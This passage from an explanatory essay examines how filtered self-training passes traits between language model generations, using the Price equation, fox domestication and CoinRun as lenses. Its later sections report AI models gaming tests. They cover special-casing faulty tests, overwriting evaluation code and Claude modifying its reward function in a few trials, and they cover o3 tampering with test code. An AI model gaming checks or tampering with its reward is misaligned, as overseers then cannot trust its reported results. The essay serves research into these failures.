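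The clearest evidence on the other side comes from very small models. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter network on correct sums of numbers with up to ten digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer than before, and the researchers added its answers to the training data. They discarded unusually short answers because leaving out digits was a common error. After 60 rounds, the network was more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits. Without the filter, performance broke down within ten rounds.

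No realistic amount of sampling would have found correct 70-digit sums at the start. The network learned to do them because learning to add ten-digit numbers made it fairly good at eleven-digit ones, and training on its correct answers to those prepared it for twelve. It gave only one answer to each problem, so random variation between attempts played no part. The novelty came from generalisation, and the filter served to stop errors from building up.

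The same method extended maze-solving from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30. For mazes, Lee and colleagues trained three networks and kept only the answers on which all three agreed. For multiplication, they used five networks and required four to agree. In one test, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%, although the filter did not use the correct answers.

These tasks have an obvious scale of difficulty, and the researchers made them a little harder each round. Few tasks outside arithmetic and puzzles can be graded so evenly. The experiment shows that a filtered loop can build an ability in many small steps, each depending on the last, which is also how biologists explain complex organs. Here, however, people designed the schedule that produced the steps.

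### Continuing and restarting

Lee and colleagues continued from the last round's weights and kept the earlier rounds' data in the mixture. Other developers restart from the original model each time. These are two different channels of inheritance. Write θ₀ for the original weights, θₖ for the weights after round k, and Δ for the change that one round of training makes. Then

continuing: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Δ

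restarting: θₖ₊₁ = θ₀ + Δ

When each round continues training from the previous round's weights, the model keeps the changes from earlier rounds, including those that don't show in the surviving texts. A trait that the new data push in neither direction stays roughly where it was. A restarted model has to learn the trait again from the texts, and it loses whatever it doesn't learn.

Suppose the filter slightly favours a habit, adding 2 points to some measure of it every round. If each round continues training the previous model, the habit is 20 points above its original level after ten rounds. Now suppose each round restarts from the original model, and the new model recovers 80% of the previous model's difference from the original, plus the 2 points. The habit is then about 9 points above its original level after ten rounds and can never rise more than 10, because at 10 points each restart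 loses as much as the filter adds. If the filter doesn't favour the habit, a 10-point difference stays at 10 when training continues but falls to about 1 after ten restarts.

The 80% figure is an illustration. More or better training data could bring it close to 100%, and repeated training could overshoot. The example also assumes that each round uses only the newest texts. Developers who restart can keep the old texts too, so the dataset grows each round even though the weights do not carry over.

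Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested that arrangement. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted each one's output four times. Programs it mispredicted at least once went into a pool, along with the correct output from running them. Each round trained a new set of adjustments to the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Average accuracy on a new exam rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7%.

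To test whether the gain came from the repeated rounds or just from more data, Schröder also trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that it had proposed itself, and it reached 14.6%. The 2.1-point difference from the multi-round result was too small to settle the question. The correct outputs came from running the programs, so the model could learn from problems it had never solved, which filtered self-training does not allow. The comparison is still useful because a gain over several rounds can look like cumulative improvement when it mostly reflects a larger dataset.

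### Personality traits over many rounds

An ability such as addition builds up because the filter and the choice of problems favour it in every round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked what happens to traits that nothing favours. They gave models one of seven traits, among them sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they called "bliss". They then trained each new model on text from its predecessor. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.)

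In the supervised experiments, models learned by imitation and normally restarted from the original each time. No filter selected for or against the trait, so these runs tested inheritance without selection. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough training examples, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score, on a scale of 1 to 100, was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth cycle or later. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers to questions, this happened in 12 of 270 trials. In the question-and-answer experiments, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers had instilled it with 24 examples but died away when they used 26. When they repeated several cases of growth with new random seeds, the trait grew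 again in 43 of 170 runs that started from the same first model, and in 1 of 170 runs that retrained the first model. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. The favoured response came from the latest model and the rejected one usually from the original, so each cycle pushed the model further in the direction it had already moved. When training continued from the last weights, superstitious optimism and bliss reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. When training restarted each time, growth occurred in only one configuration and stopped after the second cycle.

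Continuing alone did not amplify traits when the researchers used ordinary imitation on documents, with no preference for either kind of response. For hopelessness, the one trait they report testing both ways in the question-and-answer experiments, continuing and restarting gave a similar mixture of growth and collapse. This fits the calculation above, in which continuing preserves a trait but something else has to increase it. In these experiments, preference training did so. A filter that happened to favour a trait might have the same effect over many continued rounds, but the experiments did not include one.

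The models' traits were visible in the text they learned from. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a hidden trait, like those passed through number sequences in subliminal learning, also lasts over many rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They filtered out any output that contained anything besides digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the outputs that passed. That copy wrote the sequences for the next copy. They ran three such chains for ten generations.

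The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate was 55.6% after one generation of training on number sequences and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Since each generation restarted from the original model, only the number sequences could have carried the preference through ten generations.

Vo and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning on owls had shifted the first models' internal activity, and how much of that shift remained in later models. In the tenth generation, about 58% of it remained in one of the later layers. The loss slowed over time. Each model kept an average of 95.5% of its predecessor's shift between the first and fifth generations, and 98.5% between the fifth and tenth. A fixed percentage loss, as in the example with 80%, would therefore overstate how quickly the trait fades. Ten generations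 are too few to tell whether it eventually disappears.

The internal shift could persist without affecting what a model wrote. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although the shift was still measurable on every question. The researchers then took the difference in internal activity between one of these models and the original and added it to the original, which then mentioned owls in about 19% of answers, still without the prompt. A developer who tested only the later models' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

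Whether a chain got started depended on the format filter, which did not test for owls but determined how many texts were available to pass the preference on. Eight first models, trained identically except for the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Two of the three chains came from models the researchers had picked for their high pass rates, so the rates of decay may not be typical. In another chain, the first model answered mostly in words, few of its outputs passed, and the preference died out.

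## Traits that spread without being tested for

In the experiments with personality traits and owls, no filter selected for or against the traits that the models passed on. But filters often favour a trait without checking for it. If outputs with the trait pass more often than outputs without it, for whatever reason, the trait becomes more common in the training data.

### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

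*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) describes a toy that sorts marbles by letting some fall through round holes. In one batch, all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through, but they do so because they are round. Sober, a philosopher of biology, would say there is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* round ones.

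In a population of organisms, there is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outlived animals without them, there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only, because the noise did not help the animals.

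Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits over the other if they always occur together, since no mind is there to choose between them. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and causes don't need a mind. Experimenters can also find out which trait is the cause, for example by muffling a heart's noise to see whether the animal suffers, or by disabling one of two genes that usually occur together. Sober accepts that two perfectly correlated traits will spread together. Which one was selected for matters once something separates them, as when somebody drops a round green marble into the toy.

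Knowing what a filter tests doesn't tell developers everything it selects for. The filter for the clock problem checks only whether the answer is 155, but writing out the working probably helps the model reach 155, so there is selection for that too. Suppose that worked answers also tend to begin with "Great question!" There is selection of that opening, but not for it, because deleting it from every answer wouldn't change how many pass. Fewer would pass if the developers stopped the model from writing out its working.

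Both habits are hitchhiking traits in the broad sense that they spread because they are correlated with passing the filter, although it tests for neither. Biologists usually use the word more narrowly, for a useless or harmful gene that spreads because it is close to a useful one on the same chromosome. They distinguish this from pleiotropy, in which a single gene has two effects and selection for one spreads both. Filtered self-training has rough equivalents of each. Two traits can spread together because they occur in the same surviving texts, like neighbouring genes on a chromosome, or because they depend on the same weights, like two effects of a single gene.

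### Belyaev's foxes

A well-known example of unselected traits spreading comes from a Siberian fox farm, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. He suspected that many features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, were side effects of selection for behaviour. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years of the experiment, which Trut's group continued after Belyaev died.

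Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters tested each pup every month by offering it food and trying to stroke it. They didn't train the foxes, so that any change in tameness would come from breeding. In later years they let only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people, which was ample inherited variation for selection to act on. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, whose members whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. That share later rose to between 70 and 80%.

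Between the eighth and tenth generations, some foxes appeared with white patches, floppy ears or curled tails. Belyaev proposed a form of pleiotropy, in which selection for tameness changes genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry, and these genes also affect how the rest of the body develops. In line with this, tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six, and their stress hormones also rose later. But the new physical traits remained uncommon, ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

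The fox story is weaker than its fame suggests. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the nineteenth century. Canadian farm foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or ears that were slow to stand up. Belyaev's population was also small enough for genetic drift to make such traits more common by chance.

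Lord and colleagues propose three tests for whether a trait is a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait should appear, or quickly become more common, when the selection starts. It should be more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. And within the selected population, tamer animals should be more likely to have it. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up were about equally rare in both groups. For all three traits, Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have them.

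Other researchers have defended parts of the original account. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the criticism about the foxes' origins but argues that the three tests are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. *The domestication of the larynx* still treats the foxes as strong evidence, along with a similar experiment on wild-caught rats, though Lord and colleagues point out that those rats came from a population living close to people. But a small study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports the critics. It found that farmed foxes of both kinds differed more from wild foxes than from each other, so much of the change in skull shape probably came before 1959.

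The experiment therefore shows that strong selection can quickly make foxes tame, but not that selection for tameness caused the white patches. A developer can apply the same three tests to a language model much more easily. To check whether a trait appeared with the filtering, the developer can examine the model from before training. A second model, trained on randomly chosen outputs, can serve as the unselected population. Because the failed outputs are usually saved, the developer can also compare how often the trait occurs in outputs that passed and outputs that failed.

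### The Price equation

The last of those counts is half of an equation that George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a population's average for any trait, whether or not the trait affects survival:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w · Δs]

Here s is an individual's value for the trait, and T is the population's average value. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Δs is the average trait value of the individual's offspring minus the individual's own value. The covariance Cov(w, s) is positive if individuals with higher values of the trait tend to have more offspring.

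The covariance is the selection term and the rest is the transmission term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that the equation separates inheritance from the part people interpret as natural selection. For the farmer's cows, whose 10-litre advantage shrank to 3 litres in their daughters, the selection term is +10 litres and the transmission term is −7.

For a filter, an output's relative fitness is pass(y)/P(pass), and the selection term simplifies to

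E[trait | pass] − E[trait]

The filter's effect on a trait is the trait's average among the survivors minus its average among all outputs. Suppose half of a model's outputs pass, and a trait appears in 60% of those that pass and 20% of those that fail. Out of 100 outputs, 30 of the 50 survivors and 10 of the 50 failures have the trait. Filtering therefore raises its frequency from 40% in all outputs to 60% in the training data. With perfect refitting, the model would show the trait 60% of the time in the next round.

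The same quantity equals the share of outputs that fail, multiplied by the difference in the trait's frequency between passes and failures. In the example, half the outputs fail and the difference is 40 points, so the trait gains 20 points. If 90% of outputs had passed, the same difference would have added only 4 points. Hitchhiking therefore tends to slow down as a model gets better at passing a fixed filter. It also stops if all outputs have the trait or none do, because passes and failures then can't differ in it.

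The selection term can change sign from one round to the next. In the earlier example with three methods of arithmetic, the shortcut's selection term was +14 points in the first round and −5 in the second.

The transmission term is whatever separates the training data from the retrained model's behaviour:

E[trait in the new model's outputs] − E[trait | pass]

If the retrained model in the 60% example showed the trait only 55% of the time, the transmission term would be −5 points. This term includes the effects of shared weights. When training on an answer to the clock problem made worked answers to the shopping problem more common, the whole increase came from transmission, because the developers had not filtered any answers to the shopping problem.

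Restarting from the original weights also affects the transmission term. When the habit in the earlier calculation levels off at 10 points, the transmission term is −2, which cancels the selection term of +2.

Splitting the change this way lets a developer calculate the selection term for any measurable trait as soon as the filter has run, before any training. Only the transmission term requires the new model.

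### Learning to follow hints

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to language models. They trained with simple forms of GRPO, which, unlike filtered self-training, also learns from failed outputs.

One experiment began with a lookup table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Each answer had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common overall when it was more common among good answers, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones. This is selection of a trait without selection for it, because the trait itself had no effect on the reward.

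Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. It answered arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by naming one of four options. Each question came with a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers trained separate models with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and another with no hints.

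They then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. They asked each question twice, suggesting a different wrong option each time, to measure how far the hint moved the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on the models trained with 10% or 25% correct hints, or with none.

A simple calculation suggests why the threshold falls where it does. Suppose a model copies the hint in 20% of its answers and guesses at random in the rest, and a quarter of its guesses are right. If hints are right 75% of the time, copied answers pass the filter three times as often as guesses. If the retrained model reproduced the mix of passing answers exactly, one round would raise copying from 20% to 43%. If hints were right 25% of the time, they would be no better than guessing, and copying would stay at 20%.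 If they were right 10% of the time, copying would fall to 9%. Copying would help less in a model that could do the sums reliably, so the threshold probably depends on how weak the model is.

Soubki and colleagues call the copying a hitchhiking trait because the reward did not target it. By Sober's definition, however, there was selection for copying, because copying a hint that is usually right causes more answers to be right. Their biological example has a similar problem. They describe the male widowbird's long tail as correlated with fitness but not a cause of it. But in the experiment they cite, males whose tails a researcher had lengthened with glued-on feathers had more mating success, which suggests that long tails do help males reproduce. The hint experiment is still a useful warning that a filter with no mistakes in it can strongly favour a habit that fails as soon as the hints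 stop being reliable.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and measured its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity into thousands of features. They picked 15 features to follow as traits: five that were more active when the model answered correctly, five that were less active, and five with no clear connection to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, mostly within the first five steps. The third group stayed near its starting levels overall.

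The changes that the Price equation gave for these features had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes the researchers measured. The equation can't forecast changes in this form, because the researchers needed the new model to calculate each output's relative fitness, which is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The equation is also true by definition, so a correlation below 1 can only come from sampling error or something similar. The 0.98 shows that a manageable number of samples gives good estimates.

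Their selection term also covers more than the one for a filter, because the ratio of new to old probabilities reflects everything that training did, including effects through shared weights. For a trait visible in the text, this leaves the transmission term at zero, because a given answer either follows the hint or doesn't, whichever model wrote it. Internal traits are harder to handle, since training can change the activity that the same text produces. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one they measured. In an ordinary run, which trains all the layers, a feature's meaning might change.

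The researchers measured each feature's connection with correctness once, before training, and this usually indicated whether the feature would rise or fall. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an output shows an unwanted trait. A filter could similarly reject such outputs, but this works only for traits that somebody has thought of and can detect.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

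Rejecting every output that shows a bad trait may not stop a model from learning it. In 2025, researchers trained a model only on honest work to try to make it cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, the model had to write code that treated the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

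To generate the training data, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, used another model to pick out honest ones, and checked the results by hand, removing two or three cheats that model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction.

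The model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. A control model, trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place, cheated less than before. So the filter worked as intended when the prompt stayed the same, and the increase came from generating the solutions under one prompt and training on them under another.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the tests for half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them for 32%, and noted that one was wrong for 20%. For some, it considered a special case and then wrote correct code anyway. With the instruction removed, training taught the model to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to, which sometimes leads to cheating.

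Filtering cut cheating from 28% of the solutions to none, so the Price equation's selection term for cheating was as negative as it could be. All the retrained model's cheating therefore belongs to the transmission term. A developer who inspected only the final code in the training data would have had no warning that the model would cheat.

To test whether the solutions carried a hidden signal, as in subliminal learning, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before this training. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. Since hidden signals rarely pass between different base models, the readable reasoning probably accounts for at least part of the effect. The increase was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so a hidden signal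 may have added to it there.

The researchers also reported that training on their honest data produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat in the prompt. The model therefore partly learned to cheat when told to, and that training has less effect when nobody tells it to cheat.

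Mislabelled solutions are an unlikely explanation, because the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which required no judgement about cheating. But both versions used the same small set of problems, and the researchers did not report training on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. They also thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

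The same change of prompt can improve behaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* describes generating outputs under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them under prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to write special cases for faulty tests or overwrite their evaluation code, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded both.

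### Useful and useless parts of a survivor

The honest solutions passed because of their code, but training also reinforced the reasoning that came before it. This happens in any filtered loop that imitates whole texts. The gradient of a survivor is the sum of the gradients of its tokens:

∇log π(y) = Σ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where yₜ is the token at position t. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it was a decisive step, a polite phrase or a mistake that the model later corrected. An odd detour can even change the weights more than a useful step does, because the model assigned it a lower probability and so has more to learn from it. In the clock problem, the solution with two cancelling slips teaches the model both slips.

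Natural selection has a similar problem because a useful gene's neighbours on the chromosome are inherited with it, but recombination separates them over the generations. In filtered self-training, comparison across many texts has a partly similar effect. A detour that is equally common in passing and failing outputs does not become more likely on average. A ten-minute slip usually leads to a wrong answer, so it is rarer among passing outputs than among all outputs, and training on a large, fresh sample makes it less likely overall. One passing output with two slips has little effect among thousands of sound ones.

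This correction is weaker in practice, because developers often train repeatedly on a modest number of texts that an earlier model wrote. They can reduce the problem by leaving some tokens out of the training objective. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with outputs saved from earlier stages of a model's training. They kept the outputs with correct results and had another model, GLM-5.2, mark the passages worth imitating. They left the rest of each output in place as context but did not train the model to produce it, so the model could learn to correct a mistake without learning to make it.

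They also discarded some correct outputs entirely, such as those that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, presumably including the solution with two slips. In one experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they kept 31,228 of 42,558 correct outputs. Before this training, the model averaged 58.4% on six tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. Training the model to imitate every correct output in full lowered the average to 57.7%. Imitating the smaller set in full gave 58.5%, and imitating only the marked passages of that set gave 62.2%.

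The last two results come from the same texts, so the 3.7-point difference is due to the choice of tokens. In separate experiments on mathematics and programming, the advantage was smaller, between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Some of the advantage may also reflect GLM-5.2's judgement, which adds information that a filter checking only outcomes would not.

Useless passages persisted throughout training. During a reinforcement learning run on mathematics, the share of tokens in correct answers that GLM-5.2 left unmarked fell only from 11.6% to 9.3%. During a run on programming, it rose from 22.7% to 28.1%. Most of the unmarked material in mathematics was mistakes that the model later corrected, while in programming it was mainly unnecessary exploration.

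GLM-5.2 judged the passages by reading them, which does not show which ones caused the output to pass. A developer could test that more directly, much as geneticists disable one gene at a time. The developer would delete a step from an output that passed, have the model continue from that point many times, and check whether the pass rate falls. This would take far more computation than reading the text once.

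## Why passing a filter need not produce a wish to pass

Filtering could spread the aim of passing the filter in the same way that it spreads a habit of copying hints. A model might begin to write whatever it expects the filter to keep, and choose its method and tone for that purpose. Such a model is a fitness-seeker, and would choose passing over a correct answer if it could not have both. An adaptation-executer has habits that lead its outputs to pass, but it doesn't aim at passing.

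People who argue about which kind of policy training produces often confuse two claims. The weaker claim is that selecting for something does not guarantee a policy that wants it. The stronger claim is that a policy selected this way is unlikely to want it. One counterexample proves the weaker claim, and the human taste for sugar is one. The stronger claim is about frequency, so it needs either many cases or a good account of how training works.

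### Habits and aims that pass equally often

Suppose one policy answers the clock problem by converting both times to minutes and subtracting. Another policy first works out what answer the checker probably has stored, concludes that it must be the true difference, and then converts and subtracts. Both write 155. The filter's verdict, pass(y), depends only on the text y, so both policies pass. If attempts that aim at passing succeed exactly as often as attempts that don't, the selection term in the Price equation is zero for that aim.

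The premise that selection depends only on results therefore holds for filtered self-training, even if the filter covers the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, if developers had a second model reject every attempt that mentions the checker, this would favour attempts that don't mention it, whatever aim lay behind them.

Unlike the filter, the training step depends on how the model produced a text, because the gradient is calculated through the network's internal computations. Training on a text that passed the filter therefore tends to strengthen the computations that helped produce it, whether they included guesses about the checker or only arithmetic.

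The premise that simple proxies suffice holds only for some filters. In the clock problem, arithmetic is enough, and thinking about the checker only adds words and chances for error. A faulty filter can make such thinking useful. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, a policy that aims at a high score will write long answers, but so will a policy with a habit of writing at length, and the habit takes less computation. Aiming at the score is worth the extra computation mainly when the filter's faults vary from prompt to prompt in ways the model can infer, so that no simple habit covers them all.

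The comparison's remaining premise is that the environment later changes. It changes when developers release a model, because users ask different questions and no filter checks the answers. Nobody can use answers to distinguish a policy that aims to pass from one that only has the habits that usually lead to passing, until a case arises where those habits don't lead to passing.

### CoinRun

The standard example of such a separation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. Ringer recounts that when they moved the coin to the left, the agent still headed right.

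Ringer concluded that the reward had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, because both led to the same behaviour in the training levels. This explanation is simpler than Ringer's first one, which was that the agent had wanted the coin during training and something else in the test.

The result is also evidence against this agent pursuing reward, since a reward-seeking agent that understood the game would have gone to the coin. But if the agent had gone to the coin, the test could not have shown whether it was pursuing coins or reward, because that would require a coin that brings no reward.

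CoinRun shows that the modest claim holds for trained networks. It gives little support to the stronger claim, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and most training is more varied than that. Still, filtering needs a fair amount of variety to separate going right from going to the coin. Suppose half of a model's attempts go right and half go to the coin, and that going right fails whenever the coin is elsewhere. Ten rounds of filtering with perfect refitting raise the share of coin-seeking attempts from 50% to only 55% if the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels, but to 90% if it is elsewhere in 20%.

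Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but the explanation requires only a score that depends on results, and a filter also gives such a score. Similarly, the language models that learned to follow usually correct hints then followed wrong ones.

### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Turner was objecting to the common assumption that a capable agent will by definition try to get as much reward as possible. Textbooks encourage this assumption when they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. Turner later defended and partly revised the argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

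Like Ringer's, the argument starts from the fact that the training program uses reward only to change the weights. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because its training has never strengthened a choice made to get the button pressed.

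Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want reward, because evolution selected for fitness and did not produce animals that maximise fitness. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

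This part of the argument applies to filtered self-training because the outputs that pass the filter reach the training program as ordinary text with no reward attached.

### The reply from low loss

Other researchers replied that Turner had dismissed the best reason to expect reward-seeking. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is lower when the policy earns more reward. If training could produce either of two models, a lower loss is a good reason to expect one over the other. A policy that understands its situation and picks whatever it expects to earn reward should earn more of it than one that just tries to complete the task, because in practice reward and task never match exactly. For example, a model that people rate could nearly always score slightly higher by working out which answer the raters will like most.

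The same critics doubted that a model must already be thinking about reward before training can strengthen such thoughts. GPT-3, an early large language model, started from random weights, so it could not have used the meanings of words at first. Training produced that ability because it improved the model's predictions.

Turner answered that a lower loss explains why an outcome would be good by the training's standard, but not how it would come about. Turner also pointed out that GPT-3's training supplied the correct next word every time, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken what the agent happened to do.

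Filtered self-training combines these two cases. Its training step is the same kind of next-word prediction that produced GPT-3, but the text comes from the model's own attempts. To predict the attempts that pass the filter well, a model has to distinguish them from failures. If the checker is right, knowing arithmetic helps with this as much as knowing the checker does. The low-loss argument therefore favours a fitness-seeker only to the extent that aiming to pass produces more passes.

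A calculation shows how much the size of that advantage matters. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts a model considers what the filter will keep, and that 95% of these attempts pass. Suppose also that refitting is perfect, as in the example with three methods.

| Pass rate of the other attempts | Share of filter-minded attempts after ten rounds | Rounds until they are the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | never |
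| 90% | 1.7% | 85 |
| 50% | 86% | 8 |

The reply is right about the direction of change, but the speed depends on how often honest attempts fail. Three rounds would barely change the middle row. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of small steps with fresh samples, so a small advantage has far more time to build up. If none of the initial attempts involve reasoning about the filter, this calculation never produces any that do. The GPT-3 example is a reason not to rely on that, since training can also build new computations.

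A fitness-seeker's possible advantage also depends on the type of filter. With a fixed pass mark, it shrinks as the model improves. Once ordinary attempts pass 98% of the time, no aim can multiply its share by more than 1/0.98, or about 1.02, in a round. The advantage doesn't shrink this way when the filter keeps the best of n outputs. In best-of-four, an output at the 60th percentile is 1.7 times as likely to be kept as one at the median, however good the model is. A commenter on Turner's later essay suggests that models might learn to maximise reward more readily if programming tasks gave graded scores instead of a pass or a fail.

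Training on varied tasks could also favour a general aim. Turner acknowledges that if the tasks range from mazes to sonnets, training might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task, but skill at mazes only on mazes. But training on so many tasks selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves, so variety alone isn't enough to predict which of the two will result.

### Avoiding experiences that would change an aim

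Turner gives another reason why training might not produce a reward-seeker. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. If people tried everything, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. People refuse addictive drugs partly because they can foresee how the drugs would change what they want.

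Turner describes an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry. It can now enter a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent cares about raspberries and understands that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries in future, it may stay out of the maze and so never have the experience that would have changed it.

One critic found this combination of abilities odd, arguing that an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and so should go and get it. The critic was sure that planning systems such as EfficientZero, which choose actions by their predicted reward, would take the blueberry. Another commenter replied that predicting a reward is different from valuing it, because an agent may choose by a learned estimate of what is worthwhile, and that estimate can differ from the reward.

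The critic's example doesn't apply to filtered self-training, because the model writes text without any built-in step that maximises predicted reward. Training could still produce a network that does such planning internally. The loop shares the limit on exploration, because an output that the model never produces cannot survive the filter. Deliberate avoidance also requires the model to know that it is in training and what the training would do to it.

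### Cheating by language models

By 2025, language models often passed tests in ways their developers had not intended, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Many people called this "reward hacking" and took it as proof that Turner was wrong. In the later essay, Turner distinguishes two things the term covers: specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the test, and reward optimisation, where it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input a particular reward model scores highest.

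Turner considers nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming. The main evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, designed to lead the model Claude by stages towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the tested models seldom tampered with their reward, but much weaker evidence about their aims, because a reward optimiser could also give ordinary answers that it expects to score well. Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is doing this.

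A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle what it wants. A model that writes about getting high reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what people have written about AI. Or it may want reward, as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Turner proposes that "reliably" should mean more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

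A commenter on the essay thinks that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has something between a habit and a wish for reward. In this view, o3 really does want to "solve the task", and it sometimes does things that training never rewarded if they fit its idea of a solution, which can include tampering with the code that tests its work. The commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, but thinks reinforcement learning may make capable models at least partly into fitness-seekers. This is an informal impression of one model. If it is right, o3 would count as a fitness-seeker in the broad sense of aiming at something close to passing.

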